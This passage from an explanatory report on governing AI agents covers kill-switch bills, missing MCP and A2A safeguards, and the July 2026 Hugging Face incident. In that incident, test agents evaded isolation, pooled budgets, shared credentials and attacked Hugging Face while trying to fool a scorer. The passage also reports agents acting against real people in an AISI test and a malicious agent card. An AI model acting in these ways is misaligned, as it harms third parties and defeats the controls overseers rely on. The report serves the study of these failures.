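The definition also excludes structured testing, so Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the law would cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough. He also fears that companies would do the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety.

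The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January, when unfinished bills lapse. IT Brew mentions a separate Senate bill, announced in September, that proposes an "emergency button". In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on which ideas could become law.

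In Britain, supporters tried to add a similar power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. An early version in the House of Commons, UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, during an emergency. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected his amendment, arguing that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*. That is a fair reason not to treat a national switch as a complete answer, but a minister could still use one against a harmful system inside the country.

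According to Gulf News, California Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 tells experts to develop recommendations, including emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks that they work. The order does not mean that such a shutoff exists.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, that neither federal nor state officials could cut off an AI system's electricity both quickly and lawfully. If a company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. They would also have to find the machines, which might keep running on on-site backup power, as data centres did in two recent cases when they lost their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that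 decision.

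## Agents that act outside the protocol

MCP and A2A rules cover only messages sent through those protocols, and they work only if the software at both ends follows them. If the coffee wholesaler limits "place_order" calls but also takes orders on its website, an agent with a web browser can place orders there that don't count toward the limit. Companies leave out many safeguards for ordinary reasons such as cost. In a few cases, capable agents have worked around the controls placed on them.

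### Safeguards missing from the software

Most programmers use a software development kit, a ready-made library that builds and reads a protocol's messages. If a kit omits a check, every server built on it lacks that check unless the server's programmers add it.

*MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the MCP specification with the official Python and TypeScript kits and found 13 gaps in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit. For example, a server can state how much weight to give cost when choosing a model, as a number from 0 to 1, but the Python kit accepted 1,001. Both kits passed every applicable check in the official test suite, which missed all 32 gaps. The study also tested 32 public servers with two malformed web addresses, and every server accepted both. These gaps are mostly minor, but they show that software can pass the official tests without enforcing the protocol's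 rules. The kits in the study still used sessions, which MCP's July 2026 release removed, so newer versions may have different gaps.

Many of the rules are also optional. *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) sorted the 275 rules in the June 2025 version of MCP.

| Type of rule | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always required | 59 | 21.5% |
| Required under certain conditions | 78 | 28.4% |
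| Recommended or optional | 138 | 50.2% |

Across the ten official kits, Yang and colleagues found 1,270 cases in which a kit did not implement a rule. Their method wrongly reports a missing rule about 14 per cent of the time, and a kit that skips a recommendation still complies with the specification. But some omissions affect safety. The TypeScript kit implemented notifications that tell clients when a server's tools change, but the Python kit did not. A client therefore can't rely on these notifications to detect whether a tool has changed since the user approved it.

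### Safeguards missing from deployed servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet and recorded how they check callers.

| Check on callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.6% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.0% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.5% |

About 70 per cent didn't use OAuth, compared with 92 per cent in the smaller group that *Exposed by Design* tested. The researchers examined a random selection of the servers without any check. Most were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, but one was a company's customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who connected to it could read more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

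OAuth doesn't guarantee security either. The researchers fully tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. But they tested only servers that let any program register as a client, and 97 per cent had flaws in that registration step. Servers that approve each client by hand may do better.

There is less evidence about A2A because few public agents use it. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, requested agent cards from 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid ones. This count would miss agents inside company networks. Two reviewers judged 282 of the cards harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency analysis agent and included an instruction to recommend it above others. The card had all the fields that A2A requires, so a check of the format alone would have accepted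 it. A2A also makes caller authentication optional.

Figures on rate limits and cancellation are scarcer. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists cancellation requests that never reach the running operation and stop requests that the software ignores. In one case, a programmer called a function to stop a stream of output, but the stream continued. Such reports show that cancellation fails in practice, but not how often.

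### Why companies leave safeguards out

Yang and colleagues trace the optional rules to MCP's aim of working with many kinds of agents. For example, a notice about changed tools is useful to an agent whose tools change often, but not to one with a fixed set. The kits' developers treat optional rules as features they can skip.

Companies that run servers also have commercial reasons to skip safeguards. If the wholesaler introduces a login that one in five shops can't use with their current software, it loses those shops' orders the same day. In return, it gets protection against a cascade that may never happen, and others, such as the importer, share the benefit. A wholesaler that considers only its own costs and benefits may reasonably decide against the login, even if all the companies together would be better off with it.

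Another reason is that developers deploy servers quickly. *Exposed by Design* confirmed 464 MCP servers in one round of measurements, and 41.6 per cent of them had disappeared three days later. The study takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review. Some of the servers were probably short-lived demonstrations that did not need a full review.

### The Hugging Face incident

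In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An OpenAI technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both dated 26 August, describe the incident. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research joined its investigation.

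The test measured how well agents could exploit weaknesses in software. To see the agents' full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its commercial models have. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

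Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. The agents looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined it. In their recorded reasoning, these agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but also that it could help the other agents.

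The attack had some features of a runaway dynamic. One agent's discovery prompted others to test it and post their own results, which prompted further attempts. But the number of agents also grew because OpenAI started new groups on 10 and 11 July, so that growth can't be used to estimate R. Activity dropped on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR doesn't know why the runs ended. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day.

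### Limits designed for one agent

Isolation and individual budgets are meant to restrict each agent separately, so they work less well once agents can pool their resources. According to METR, some agents acted as recruiters, finding others with little budget left and persuading them to spend it on experiments that would help the group but probably make those agents fail their own tasks. The budgets still capped each agent's spending, but the group could decide how to use what was left.

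If each agent has a budget of 100 calls, no single agent can carry out an attack that takes 5,000 calls, but 50 agents can do it together without any of them exceeding its budget. Enforcing a limit on the group's total would require counting calls at a point that all the agents use, such as a shared service.

Communication also makes rare successes more important. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way around a control, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 1,200 does so is

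1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70 per cent.

A control that stops 99.9 per cent of agents when they are tested one at a time is likely to let through only one or two of 1,200 agents that can't communicate. But if the first agent to get past it posts its method, all 1,200 can use it. Permissions have the same weakness. In July, agents posted credentials they had found, which other agents could then use.

OpenAI had some warning that agents were acting as a group. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff linked it to an earlier run of the same test and an improvised message board, but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. In early July, heavy activity by agents made an internal service unavailable. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and closed the routes it had found, then resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to communicate.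 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. So a group limit would also have needed an automatic stop, or staff who treated the alert as a reason to intervene.

The reduced safeguards make it hard to apply these findings to agents in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. It also says that its system for reviewing tool calls would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI ran these tests itself and designed them after it knew what had happened. METR's investigation was also limited, because OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information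 from the report. METR also relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed similar behaviour on a smaller scale later that month. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and no agent broke out of its test environment. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but the project's human maintainer refused it. One agent also left accounts and files in public that later agents reused, so the runs influenced one another.

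When METR called for independent investigations of such cases, it had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Calculating a rate would also require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

### Controls that don't need the agent's cooperation

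Some controls also work on agents that ignore the protocol, because the check runs on a machine that the agent doesn't control.

| Who applies the control | What they can block | What they can't block |
|---|---|---|
| Network operator | Traffic to addresses that aren't on an approved list | Traffic that an approved address passes on |
| Credential issuer | New tokens and the use of revoked ones | Tokens from other issuers |
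| Service called | Any request to the service | Requests to other services |
| Computing provider | Model output and computing time | Copies that run elsewhere |

The service that receives an agent's requests needs the least information to stop it. Hugging Face only had to recognise the harmful requests and refuse them. It cut off the attackers on 13 July, a week before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible. Hugging Face had also replaced two of the exposed credentials by the time OpenAI contacted it on 20 July.

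A computing provider can stop an agent everywhere on its own machines only if it finds every copy. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all jobs that used the family of research models behind the attack. It then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI owned the models and managed the machines; an agent whose owner rents computers from several providers would be harder to find.

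A list of approved network addresses does little to restrict agents if it includes a service that forwards requests to the rest of the internet. OpenAI has since added two separate layers of network control for high-risk tests, one around each agent's environment and one around the wider group of machines. It also tries to ensure that agents can't change their own network limits.

The best place for such a control in the restocking example is the wholesaler's order database, because every order ends up there. Suppose each shop may place 50 orders a day, but the wholesaler counts MCP calls, A2A messages and website orders separately. A shop's agent can then place 40 orders by each route, or 120 in all, without reaching any limit. A limit on total orders in the database would stop the agent at 50, whichever routes it used.

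These controls fail if agents can take over the systems that enforce them. In July, agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's internal infrastructure. The company now recommends several independent controls for each security goal because it assumes agents may attack the controls.

### Disagreement over priorities

Researchers disagree about which of these problems deserves the most effort. Tomašev and colleagues give priority to infrastructure that many agents share, such as markets with verified identities, monitoring and halts. Reid and colleagues recommend similar measures for marketplaces. Their main argument is that agents that would each pass a test alone can cause harm in combination. The restocking cascade, for example, has no faulty agent to repair. The Hugging Face incident also supports this argument, because METR found that the group reached milestones that even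 long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

One objection is that agents don't have to stay within the infrastructure built for them. Shared systems can even connect agents that would otherwise be separate, as the message board did. Shared infrastructure is therefore most useful for agents whose owners want to follow the rules. Those owners probably include most shops and wholesalers, but not attackers.

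Others expect sufficiently capable agents to defeat any such infrastructure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers can't reliably determine the goals of a superhuman AI system, and that people couldn't contain one. They want governments to stop the development of such systems. People who hold less drastic versions of this view favour alignment research, which aims to make a system's goals match those its developers intended. An argument for both positions is that an agent needs to find only one route that the controls don't block. The agents in OpenAI's test found a new way to communicate within days of the company closing the old one.

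But those agents could be stopped. Hugging Face shut them out, and during the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. In the AISI case, one careful maintainer kept malicious code out of the project. Controls that would fail against a much more capable system can still prevent harm from current ones. This argument weakens if agents' abilities improve faster than the controls, or if the first serious failure is irreversible. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

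A third group treats most failures as ordinary faults in systems with many connected parts. Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from how programmers organise groups of agents, so better models alone won't fix them. Lost cancellations, repeated requests and missing checks are common in such systems, and engineers have decades of experience with them. Repairs also spread easily. If the maintainers of the Python kit add a missing check, every server that installs the update gets it. Even the Hugging Face incident had some ordinary causes, including impossible tasks, shared credentials and an alert that didn't lead staff to stop the test.

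Repairing ordinary faults is a sensible place to start, because it also removes openings that capable agents could use. But a capable agent, unlike a software bug, may look for another route after a fix, and the most frequent faults may not cause the most harm. Suppose a company has 1,000 ordinary faults a year that cost $1,000 each, for a total of $1 million. A coordinated attack that costs $100 million would average $5 million a year if it happened once in 20 years, but $500,000 a year if it happened once in 200 years. Nobody has enough evidence to say which rate is closer to the truth.
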